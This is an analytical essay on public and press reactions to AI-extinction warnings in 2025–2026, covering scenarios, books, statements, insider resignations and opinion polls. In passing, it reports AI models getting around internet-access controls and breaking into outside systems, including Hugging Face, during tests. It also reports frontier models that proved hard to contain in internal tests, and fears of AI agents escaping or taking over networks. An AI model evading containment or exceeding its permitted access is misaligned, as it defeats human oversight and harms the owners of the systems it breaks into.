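In 2025, campaigners and former insiders tried a story, a book and a petition. Reviewers judged each by different standards.

*AI 2027*, published on 3 April, is a month-by-month scenario by a small group that included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In it, a fictional company uses AI to automate its own research, which sets off an intelligence explosion. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AI kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and people survive, although a very small group holds most of the power.

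Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario "AI 2027" with the caution that "nobody has a crystal ball", because such stories help people notice important questions. Ali Farhadi, who had succeeded Oren Etzioni at the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Both were responding to its content, and their views do not really conflict, since a scenario can raise good questions and still be a poor forecast. In The New Yorker, Joshua Rothman compared it with the work of Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expected AI to spread slowly through the economy like other technologies. Reporters mentioned that Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, had worked at OpenAI, but they treated this as a reason to read it rather than a substitute for discussing its content.

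The title caused some trouble because a date in a title is easily read as a prediction. Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose 2027 as a plausible year, but their own median forecasts were somewhat later. In May, three months after his speech in Paris, Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them, so they cannot choose the goals the systems end up with. In their view, a superintelligence with slightly alien goals would use the world's resources for its own purposes, and people would die as a side effect. They want an international ban on building superintelligence, enforced if necessary by military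 strikes on data centres.

Many of the book's supporters stopped short of agreeing with it. On ControlAI's page, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that readers who agree "with only a quarter" of it will still want governments to be more cautious. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls it worth reading "to understand the basic case". ControlAI chose these quotations to persuade people, so they are a poor guide to opinion, but even they are hedged. In The Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions "hard to swallow".

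The hostile reviews were much harsher than anything *AI 2027* received, and more often criticized style. Stephen Marche complained in the New York Times about the book's parables and wrote that it read like "a Scientology manual", hinting at the kind of people who would write it. Adam Becker, in The Atlantic, called it "tendentious and rambling" but also said it failed to make a scientific case. New Scientist's Jacob Aron found it readable but its argument "fatally flawed", and repeated the distraction argument by saying people should worry about climate change instead. Steven Levy of Wired found the scenarios too bizarre to believe, but could not be sure they were wrong.

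The title caused some of this. "Everyone dies" omits the "could" that careful reporters had tried to keep in their headlines since 2014, so a reviewer who thought extinction was only possible had to disagree with the title. The parables were a real weakness too. But an irritating book can still be right, and the reviewers who spent their space on what irritated them left readers no better able to judge the argument.

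The Future of Life Institute published the third warning on 22 October. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

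Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the text made a specific demand, so a chief executive who was building superintelligence could hardly sign it. News stories still began with the signatories, usually the royal couple. The Associated Press put Harry and Meghan in its headline, and The Guardian described them as joining "AI pioneers". Hawking had Russell's article behind him, but nobody supposed that the Duke of Sussex had studied the control problem. Readers could infer from his signature only that the subject had become respectable enough for him to support publicly.

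Russell defended the statement as a proposal "to require adequate safety measures" rather than a ban in the usual sense. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, called such statements "counterproductive and silly" because nobody could turn them into policy. This is a fair criticism of the argument, since the statement does not specify who would declare a scientific consensus or how a government would recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded. Ball's objection does not address the claim that superintelligence is dangerous, though.

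Some people who wanted action on AI had begun to doubt that such warnings could work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They also found that internet searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low, even around the famous statements of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, when the press reported that a teenager, Adam Raine, had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot.

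Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to people avoiding thoughts of death, underestimating exponential growth and struggling to care about something that has never happened to anyone. They grant that *AI 2027* won some attention, but say it did not last. They are campaigners looking for a message that mobilises people, not just one that people read or believe. The bestseller list and The Guardian's readership figures suggest that plenty of people will read about extinction, though they may not do anything afterwards.

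### The model that Anthropic held back

Trippenbach and colleagues raise an obvious objection to their own theory. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did move the public. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered bombed cities. There were no comparable images or memories of superintelligence, and until 2026 reporters mostly had only opinions to work from. In January of that year Amodei added one more chief executive's opinion, writing that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023.

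In April, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was so much better at hacking than earlier ones. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software.

This was easier to report than a warning about superintelligence because a company had kept a product off the market and given a specific reason, at least part of which outsiders could check. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) found that Mythos was the first model to break through its small simulated company network. Reporters could therefore ask how well the model hacked, which could be tested. In 2014, they had mostly asked whether Stephen Hawking was qualified to comment on AI.

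There were good reasons for doubt. Anthropic sold AI to businesses, and withholding a product advertises its power. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, had also held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because people might misuse it. OpenAI released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse, and GPT-2 soon looked weak.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in the field, reviewed the public evidence that June in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Epoch found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them. So the announcement was more than publicity, but many readers would have taken it to mean a break with the past, and a seven-month lead is more modest than that.

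On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. A cynic could conclude that Anthropic had stressed the danger only while the publicity was useful. The company could reply that it had used the time to repair software and build the safeguards, which is roughly what the signatories of the pause letter had asked companies to do.

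Mythos is only partly comparable to the machines in earlier warnings, because its danger lay in what people could do with it. Criminals could use a model that breaks into a bank's computers on command, whereas Wiener worried about machines that their own operators could not stop. The two dangers are connected, since a machine would need to be good at hacking to escape. But a reader could accept everything Anthropic said about Mythos and still agree with LeCun that people would remain in charge.

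## September to December 2026: warnings from company insiders

In July 2026, two AI companies admitted that their models had broken into other people's computers. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed three break-ins by its Claude models during tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet.

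Hawking and Hinton had no such incident to point to. That month more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, as Lichtenberg reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026). The letter drew far less attention than one employee did in September.

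### Seven posts and a reply

On the evening of 8 September, California time, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In seven posts he accused both companies of racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who chose sensible-sounding words for the press were frightened in private.

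Stanciuc (2026) gave a careful early summary of Coxon's argument in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not accuse either of faking it. His reason was that researchers who could see the hazards carried on, believing that a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

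Much of Coxon's testimony was about what other people believed, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, confirmed it about 80 minutes later. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic on alignment, the problem of making a model's behaviour and goals match what people want. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his reply. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He believed Anthropic was doing its best, but admitted that the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one.

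Press accounts described Hubinger in different ways. Zeteo gave his title as "Alignment Science Lead". Lichtenberg wrote that he led the Alignment Science team, while Hall's Scientific American article, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, called him "an alignment science lead", which allows for more than one. Stanciuc gave him a higher rank, "serving executive". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called him "another Anthropic researcher", and Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, described him as a 29-year-old who had done some "off-the-cuff calculations".

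The outlets that gave Hubinger's title agree on "lead", which describes a senior research post. "Executive" seems to have been Stanciuc's own inference. Hubinger was a senior specialist in the problem he was describing, but he was giving a personal estimate. Readers who were told he was an executive could easily mistake it for an admission by the company, and those who were told he was 29 could mistake it for a junior employee's panic.

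Anna Wang of Anthropic then wrote that the sentiment was common among her peers there and at Google DeepMind, where she used to work. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that thinking about how to prevent such a disaster had been his day job. Zeteo collected these posts under a headline about nine AI experts warning that AI "could kill us all very soon". One of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, had written that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, though he found the pace of development frightening and thought AI could go badly in several ways.

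### From X to the evening news

The next night, Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of current models than of AI that people use to make AI more intelligent. On the BBC's *Newsnight*, Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Hinton had been giving similar odds for two years, though his covered a longer period.

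Coxon also told CBS that the danger did not look very different from *Terminator*. Reporters had been adding that comparison to other people's warnings since at least 2014, which usually annoyed the people they quoted.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on 12 September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report, summarises his two reasons as AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that slowing down would be worth the cost, and said governments were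 needed for international coordination.

The next day Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post comparing the two men's texts, found that they agreed about the danger but hardly about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. A news story that reported only Amodei's agreement would have left out their main dispute, over whether Anthropic should keep building AI.

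### Senators and a "Hoax Buster"

Some politicians took the warning seriously. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, called the risk "scary as hell". A former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, had announced the bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon quit. They unveiled it as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Coxon's resignation gave them a witness and a much larger audience.

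President Trump dismissed the warnings. CP24's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026) reported that on 13 September he blamed "very negative forces" for raising concerns about AI that would not come true. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes his posts from the following day, in which he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and mocked the idea of robots marching into American cities. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. That afternoon he telephoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Over the speakerphone, Trump assured the audience that the robots would not take over.

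Trump gave almost no reasons for thinking the danger was not real. He compared it with climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and argued that slowing down would help China, which could be true even if the danger were real. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, which is hard to reconcile with the view that there was nothing to fear.

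*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026), a report for Axios, pointed out that Trump was describing an old technical debate in the language he had used about the Russia investigation and his impeachments. Kasperson and colleagues wrote about experts who argue over a hazard, but said less about what happens when a president tells his supporters that believing in the hazard is disloyal. Cruz's reaction shows that opinion had not simply divided by party, at least in that first week.

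### Why this resignation and not the others

Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), another Associated Press story, reported that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The figure counts views, and one person can account for several, but it is still far larger than the figures for two similar resignations. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had lost out to "shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, writing that the world was in peril.

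In paddo's view, the replies made the difference. Colleagues had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations, but this time they confirmed the story, and one of them gave a number. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, in which people begin to voice a belief they had kept private once they see others voicing it. The view counts give this some support. By 10 September, Hubinger's reply had 40.2 million views, while the particular post he was answering had 24.1 million.

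Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, put more weight on the circumstances. People had tried to raise alarm about AI risk for years, but Lambert argued that the public only became receptive in 2026, because of the Hugging Face attack and results such as OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Lambert added that fear sells.

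Frightening stories drew readers just as well in 2024, though, so fear cannot explain why Coxon got so much more attention than Leike. The mathematics can't have done much to make people more receptive either, since OpenAI published that solution on the day Coxon resigned. The break-ins are a better explanation, but the employees' letter also came after a break-in, and its signatories were more numerous and more senior than Coxon's backers.

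| Warning | Someone resigned | After the July break-ins | Serving colleagues agreed in public | Views on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Yes | No | Mostly silent | 6.1 million |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Yes | No | Mostly silent | About 1 million |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | No | Yes | Yes | No figure |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 169 million by 13 September |

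Only Coxon's warning combined a resignation, a break-in and colleagues who agreed. A resignation gives reporters a person who has given something up, a break-in gives them an event, and colleagues who agree make the person hard to dismiss as a crank. The letter's message was also much duller, since it asked for support for tools, while Coxon wrote that companies were gambling with people's lives. This explanation fits the four cases, but several others might too, and luck probably played a part. Lambert thought that nobody, including Coxon, knew the posts would spread so far.

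Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, a Fortune newsletter, offered a simpler explanation: the message was old, but people were finally scared enough to believe it. That is doubtful, because a YouGov survey for Yahoo News had found that in October 2025 a majority of Americans already thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September, people may have started talking more about a belief they already held.

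### What an insider knows

Headline writers identified Coxon by his employer, whereas they had introduced Hawking by name and Hinton as a "godfather" of AI. Most readers knew Coxon only as an "Anthropic researcher", and some outlets overstated that credential. Fortune's full headline on the Associated Press story referred to what he saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", though the article correctly reported that he had spent the three years at two companies.

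Coxon worked at Anthropic only briefly, and not on alignment. Bode put his time there at four months, and Tenbarge (2026), in *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, put it at about six weeks, or a few months at most. The blogger paddo says that Coxon was there for four months and that he started in July, which cannot both be right, since even a start on 1 July would make it less than ten weeks.

His short tenure matters less than his critics supposed, because ten weeks is long enough to learn what colleagues say over lunch, which is what he reported. Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, could not have reported those conversations. Nor could he have known whether Anthropic had a plan for controlling a superintelligence. An insider could, and Hubinger was about as well placed to know as anyone.

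Nobody, inside or outside the companies, has the experience on which to base the 10 percent estimate. Lambert thought employees of the leading companies, particularly Anthropic, were out of touch and worked with a "religious energy" that would distort anyone's sense of technical progress. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason as agreement among the followers of Goldman's guru. Wolfe and Turner came from rival companies, which makes their agreement slightly stronger evidence, but researchers often move between these companies, as Coxon and Wang had.

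Lambert acknowledged that the insiders had repeatedly been right about AI's progress. They expected AI to take over more and more of the work of improving AI until humans could no longer control its progress. Lambert instead expected what he calls "lossy self-improvement". In his view, models were already superhuman at some mathematics and programming but still weak at intuition and creativity, and people would remain a bottleneck in deciding what to build and how to divide up the computers. He thought complete extinction was too unlikely to be worth discussing, but that AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure or with biological agents were well worth debating.

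Eminence and inside knowledge therefore make people credible on different questions. Working at an AI company, unlike winning a Turing Award, is evidence that someone knows what is happening inside it. An editor could have asked Coxon and Hubinger to say much more about what they had seen and rather less about what they expected.

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) criticized Coxon for supplying no screenshots, emails, or examples of leaders disregarding warning signs. Forlini also wrote that Coxon suggested no new legislation. This criticism is harsh, since Coxon's proposed temporary ban on improving models would need some. The ban took up part of one post, and most of the coverage left it out.

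### The freakout, the break-ins and the industry's story

The Wall Street Journal had the first interview with Coxon. Within four days it also covered the reaction, in a story that the Hindustan Times reprinted as *America's great AI freakout has begun* (2026). The introduction described worries reaching a boil "inside the office and around the dinner table". Vox also used "freakout" in a headline.

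The word "freakout" makes the public's state of mind the problem in the story. It suggests that people are overreacting without giving any reason to think so. Each article about how much everyone is talking also gives people more to talk about. In Kasperson and colleagues' terms, such coverage acts as a station that amplifies a message while appearing only to measure it.

Scientific American treated the problem as one of computer security. Hall interviewed Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits, who regarded the incidents so far as security incidents and thought better security practices might be the more attainable place to start. That is sensible advice about agents that enter systems they should not touch, and it does not contradict Coxon, who was talking about machines that did not exist yet. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looked much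 harder than his own work.

According to the headline, security experts saw "a familiar fight", but the second expert in the article was less reassuring. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne said that when 10,000 agents work together, "you will figure out a way" at some point. Hall also noted that existing defences had developed against human attackers, who have to sleep. Both experts worked for companies that sell security, which critics could have brought up as easily as others brought up Coxon's employer. In July, Anthropic had mainly blamed its break-ins on badly run tests, but in September, after finding a fourth, it put more of the blame on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness.

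Philip Ball, a science writer, argued in Prospect that the press had accepted the industry's version of the story. Ball thought reporters assumed that the people who make a technology must know best, and had shown "dismayingly" little interest in where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from. Ball attributed this to a myth Silicon Valley had cultivated for years, that geniuses create things no one else can understand and that these things are dangerous for that reason. Ball thought the press should challenge this framing rather than debate the probabilities.

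Ball was right about the interviews. Derbyshire's "Oh my god" is an understandable reaction to a Nobel laureate, but it would have been better to ask how Hinton arrived at the number. But the charge is too strong as a description of the press as a whole. The day after the resignation, the Guardian had quoted Sandra Wachter, who called Terminator scenarios a distraction, and Forlini and Hall published their doubts within three days.

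The history also counts against Ball's argument. His own article cites Bostrom and Hawking as forerunners, and neither was selling AI. It would also be strange for the industry to have imposed Coxon's conclusion that a private company should not be making this decision.

Bode, who writes about technology and telecommunications, was much angrier. He wrote that people without the experience or credentials to make such a claim had made it, and that a press dependent on clicks had covered it in a frenzy while failing to report the real story, that American regulators no longer function. He did take seriously the danger of criminals using AI for bioweapons or attacks on power grids, and granted that the fear of automated hacking was broadly genuine.

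His complaint about regulators deserved more attention than it got, since hardly any of the coverage discussed which agency would enforce a slowdown. But he misdescribed what he was attacking when he wrote that Coxon expected software to gain "full human-level awareness". The posts that news outlets quoted describe systems that can hack anything and acquire power and resources, none of which requires awareness, a point Samuel and Wiener argued over in 1960. Ten days after this criticism, Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the press of telling the public that software had already become aware and was about to kill everybody. The reports by the Associated Press, Scientific American and The Next Web did not make that claim.

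Zitron (2026), in *AI Is Already In Dangerous Hands*, repeated the distraction argument, objecting that Coxon never mentioned people whom chatbots had encouraged to kill themselves, or neighbourhoods breathing the exhaust of data centres' gas turbines. He also pointed out that Coxon did not want to focus too much on the Hugging Face attack, the one concrete event in his case, when Wired pressed him on it. Coxon told Wired that the problem was broader than one incident. That may be so, but he was asking readers to believe in a danger they could not see while moving quickly past the one event they could check.

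### Was it orchestrated?

Writing for the conservative site PJ Media, Thorne (2026) asked in *The Birth of a Panic* how an unknown researcher could be everywhere at once, and concluded that the alarm was no accident. Thorne quoted the physicist Andrew Côté, who believes that nearly every recent moral panic was a politically funded operation. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the coming elections and competition from open-source AI.

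The publicity was partly coordinated. The Wall Street Journal published its interview 18 minutes before Coxon's first post, and three accounts devoted to AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. Lambert suspected that Coxon had also told campaign groups in advance and asked them to spread the word. He called the result "opportunistic media coordination" and thought it was normal for anyone making an announcement.

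Planning can explain why the story started quickly, but not why it grew so large. The July letter must also have taken a great deal of planning, since it had 1,100 signatures from rival companies, yet it made less impression. Anyone who believes the story was orchestrated would also need to account for Hubinger, whose reply embarrassed his own employer, and Cruz, who belongs to the president's party. Thorne lists climate change, COVID and fear of nuclear energy as earlier manufactured waves of hysteria, but a theory that fits all of those equally well explains very little about this one.

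Readers were still entitled to know about the preparations. An article that described the thread as a troubled young man's spontaneous plea left out this information, which let critics present an ordinary press embargo as a discovery.

### Money as evidence for both sides

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and OpenAI was getting ready to follow. Nearly everyone who doubted the speakers mentioned these plans, as did some of their defenders.

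Doubters said the warnings helped sell AI. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argued that a warning of extinction also advertises the technology's extraordinary power. Tenbarge described a billionaire campaign to profit from people's panic. Defenders replied that insiders were risking their own money. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1 percent better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Coxon had left before any of his shares vested.

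Thomas's offer proves little, because nobody could accept it. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would feel the same once the share sale brought in billions. Coxon's departure is better evidence, since he gave up a well-paid job and the prospect of shares. He may have wanted other rewards, such as fame, but a person who wanted to profit from hype about Anthropic would have done better to stay.

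The chief executives' sincerity is harder to judge. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. He meant to criticize their business sense, but his question is also the obvious argument that they are sincere. Stocks slipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay as investors considered a slower expansion of AI, which gives that argument some support.

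Karpf (2026) answered in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that a company in the lead is well placed to propose that everybody slow down. Anthropic was winning the race, had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine and agreed with him that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he objected that a firm with so much at stake should not set the pace for the others, whether or not its chief executive is honest. Coxon himself had written something close to this.

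### November and the share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Amodei had signed the same organisation's one-sentence statement about extinction in 2023. The new statement accused his company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers pointed out that Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if necessary in February. The Next Web's headline mentioned the Nobel and Turing laureates who had signed. By 24 November, the organisers counted more than 1,000 signatories.

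People who mostly shared Anthropic's fears were attacking its sincerity, which the theory that warnings are advertising does not predict. But the list of signatories was mixed. It ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and included both Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, one of the sceptics of the 2010s. Someone could sign because they thought Anthropic was reckless, or because they thought it was frightening the public for nothing while doing what everyone else did. As with the pause letter of 2023, we can infer little from the number of names about why people signed.

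That month Amodei published a sequel to his essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, and wrote that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. Reporters who had spent the autumn repeating "10 percent" could usefully have asked Hubinger which choices he was assuming. Amodei's argument also suited Anthropic, whose defence was that it built AI more carefully than others.

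The warnings of extinction do not seem to have deterred investors. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November was the largest on record, at about $81 billion, and that the shares rose 17 percent on the first day. This weakens the idea that such warnings ruin a company's business, but it does not show that they helped, since investors could also consider Anthropic's profits.

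Five days later Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. According to Axios, both companies had models far more powerful than the ones they sold and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

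This was closer than Coxon's thread to the kind of evidence Forlini had asked for, because it concerned tests that companies had already run. But outsiders could not repeat the tests without access to the models, so readers still had to take the insiders' word for the results. Neither company's response was a denial. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Anthropic's shares had fallen below the offer price within a week of the sale, but by 4 December they were about 45 percent above it.

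## What opinion polls show about public belief

In early April 2023, soon after the pause letter appeared, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were, if at all, about the possibility "that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". Nineteen percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 46 percent. An earlier question in the same poll had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more likely to express concern. YouGov therefore ran a second poll of 1,000 citizens between 7 and 11 April, which added the answer that AI could not possibly end humanity and asked about eight other possible causes of extinction. In that poll, 46 percent were again very or somewhat concerned about AI.

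Nearly half the population was concerned that AI would end the human race, but AI ranked only fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66 percent each), pandemics (53) and climate change (52). A quarter of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race. Only 43 percent were concerned about the end of the human race in general, although 66 percent were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. YouGov attributes this difference to people being more likely to report concern once a pollster names a possible cause. The same thing seems to have happened in early 2026, when YouGov asked 2,177 citizens whether "a technology" would end the human race and only 41 percent were concerned, even though nuclear weapons and AI are both technologies.

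A contributor to *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, an online discussion of the 2023 results, argued that people who know nothing about a subject give pollsters answers that "don't reflect real belief" and won't affect how they vote. That goes a bit too far, because two differently designed polls agreed. The people who used AI tools most were also the most concerned, at 63 percent, compared with 37 percent of those who never used them, so ignorance of AI cannot explain all of the worry. (Frequent users may simply have been younger, though, and young adults worried much more than old ones about extinction in general.)

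### Three figures that look like a trend

In the three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, several pollsters asked about the danger from AI. Readers who compared their results with a poll from the previous autumn could easily think that fear was rising ten points at a time.

| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Whether "AI will destroy humanity" | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
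| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | Somewhat or very concerned | 73% |

The figures come from Android Central, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All three polls surveyed American adults, and Politico's surveyed 2,064.

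The three polls could produce 53, 63 and 73 percent without anybody having changed their mind, because they asked different questions. Suppose one American in ten puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 percent. These people would have answered "not likely" in the October 2025 poll, but they might well call the risk "moderate" when asked by Politico and would certainly tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned. Suppose another one in ten puts the chance at 1 percent. They would have answered "not likely" in October and "very small" to Politico, but might still tell Quinnipiac that they were concerned.

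The wording also gets weaker down the table. In October, people judged whether AI *will* destroy humanity. In Politico's poll they judged whether it *could*, and in Quinnipiac's whether it could *potentially threaten* human survival, which it could do without killing anyone.

Selective counting can just as easily make fear appear to fall. In Politico's poll, 17 percent called the destruction of humanity almost certain and 20 percent called the risk significant, a total of 37 percent. In Quinnipiac's, 38 percent were very concerned. Counting only these stronger answers, someone could report that fear had dropped from 53 percent to 37 or 38 percent in a year, which would be no more misleading than reporting a rise.

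Other polls support neither account. Only 27 percent of the 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026 thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. That is about half the figure from October, eight months earlier, though the two questions sound nearly the same. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that half of 2,000 adults thought advanced AI very likely to cause "significant harm to humanity", but its question included the condition that developers lacked proper safeguards. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which also differs from extinction.

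The answer options in a poll can affect its results. In the summer of 2025, Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reported that 69 percent of 1,509 adults were concerned about "AI dominating humans". About a month earlier, YouGov had found 43 percent concerned about AI ending the human race. Domination is easier to imagine than extinction, which probably explains some of the gap. But Verasight also offered three degrees of concern and only one way of being unconcerned, "not at all", while YouGov offered two of each. A person who was slightly worried could choose "not very concerned" in YouGov's poll but had to choose "somewhat concerned" in Verasight's.

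Some headlines overstated the result. The Express Tribune's headline matched Politico's finding that a majority saw a risk, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) turned seeing a risk into fearing it. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) went further with the same numbers, although it also reported that 22 percent saw a very small risk or none. In YouGov's *AI* (2026), 1,099 citizens could choose any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, and 54 percent chose "cautious", 47 percent "concerned" and 23 percent "scared". That poll was in spring, and people may have become more frightened by September, but calling the risk moderate does not mean being terrified.

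### The same question, asked again

Opinion may still have changed. Measuring change requires asking the same question in the same words over time, and Our World in Data's *Data update* notes that such series on AI are rare. The best one on extinction uses a YouGov question from April 2023.

| Date | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
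| November–December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | Not given | 37% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |

The later readings come from YouGov (2023), MarketingProfs and YouGov (2025). Concern fell by ten points between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, then partly recovered. The fall is too large to be sampling error. The rise from March to June 2025 is less certain, because YouGov gives a margin of error of about 4 points for the June poll, and the margin on a difference between two such polls is nearly 6 points.

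The low point came at the end of a year in which journalists were writing that talk of extinction had gone out of fashion, which fits the idea that concern follows attention. The series is only limited evidence for this, because YouGov's published readings have a one-year gap and the fall could have happened at any point in it. The recovery in 2025 was also not specific to extinction, since the share of people expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose from 40 to 47 percent over the same three months. In June 2025, after another year and a half of warnings and a Nobel Prize for Geoffrey Hinton, people were no more concerned about extinction than they had been in November 2023.

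YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned about this in September 2026, up from 42 percent in 2023. The share of conservatives who were concerned was nearly unchanged, at 44 percent compared with 45 percent in 2023. One participant in the online discussion of 2023 had guessed that the topic would "eventually become a liberal issue".

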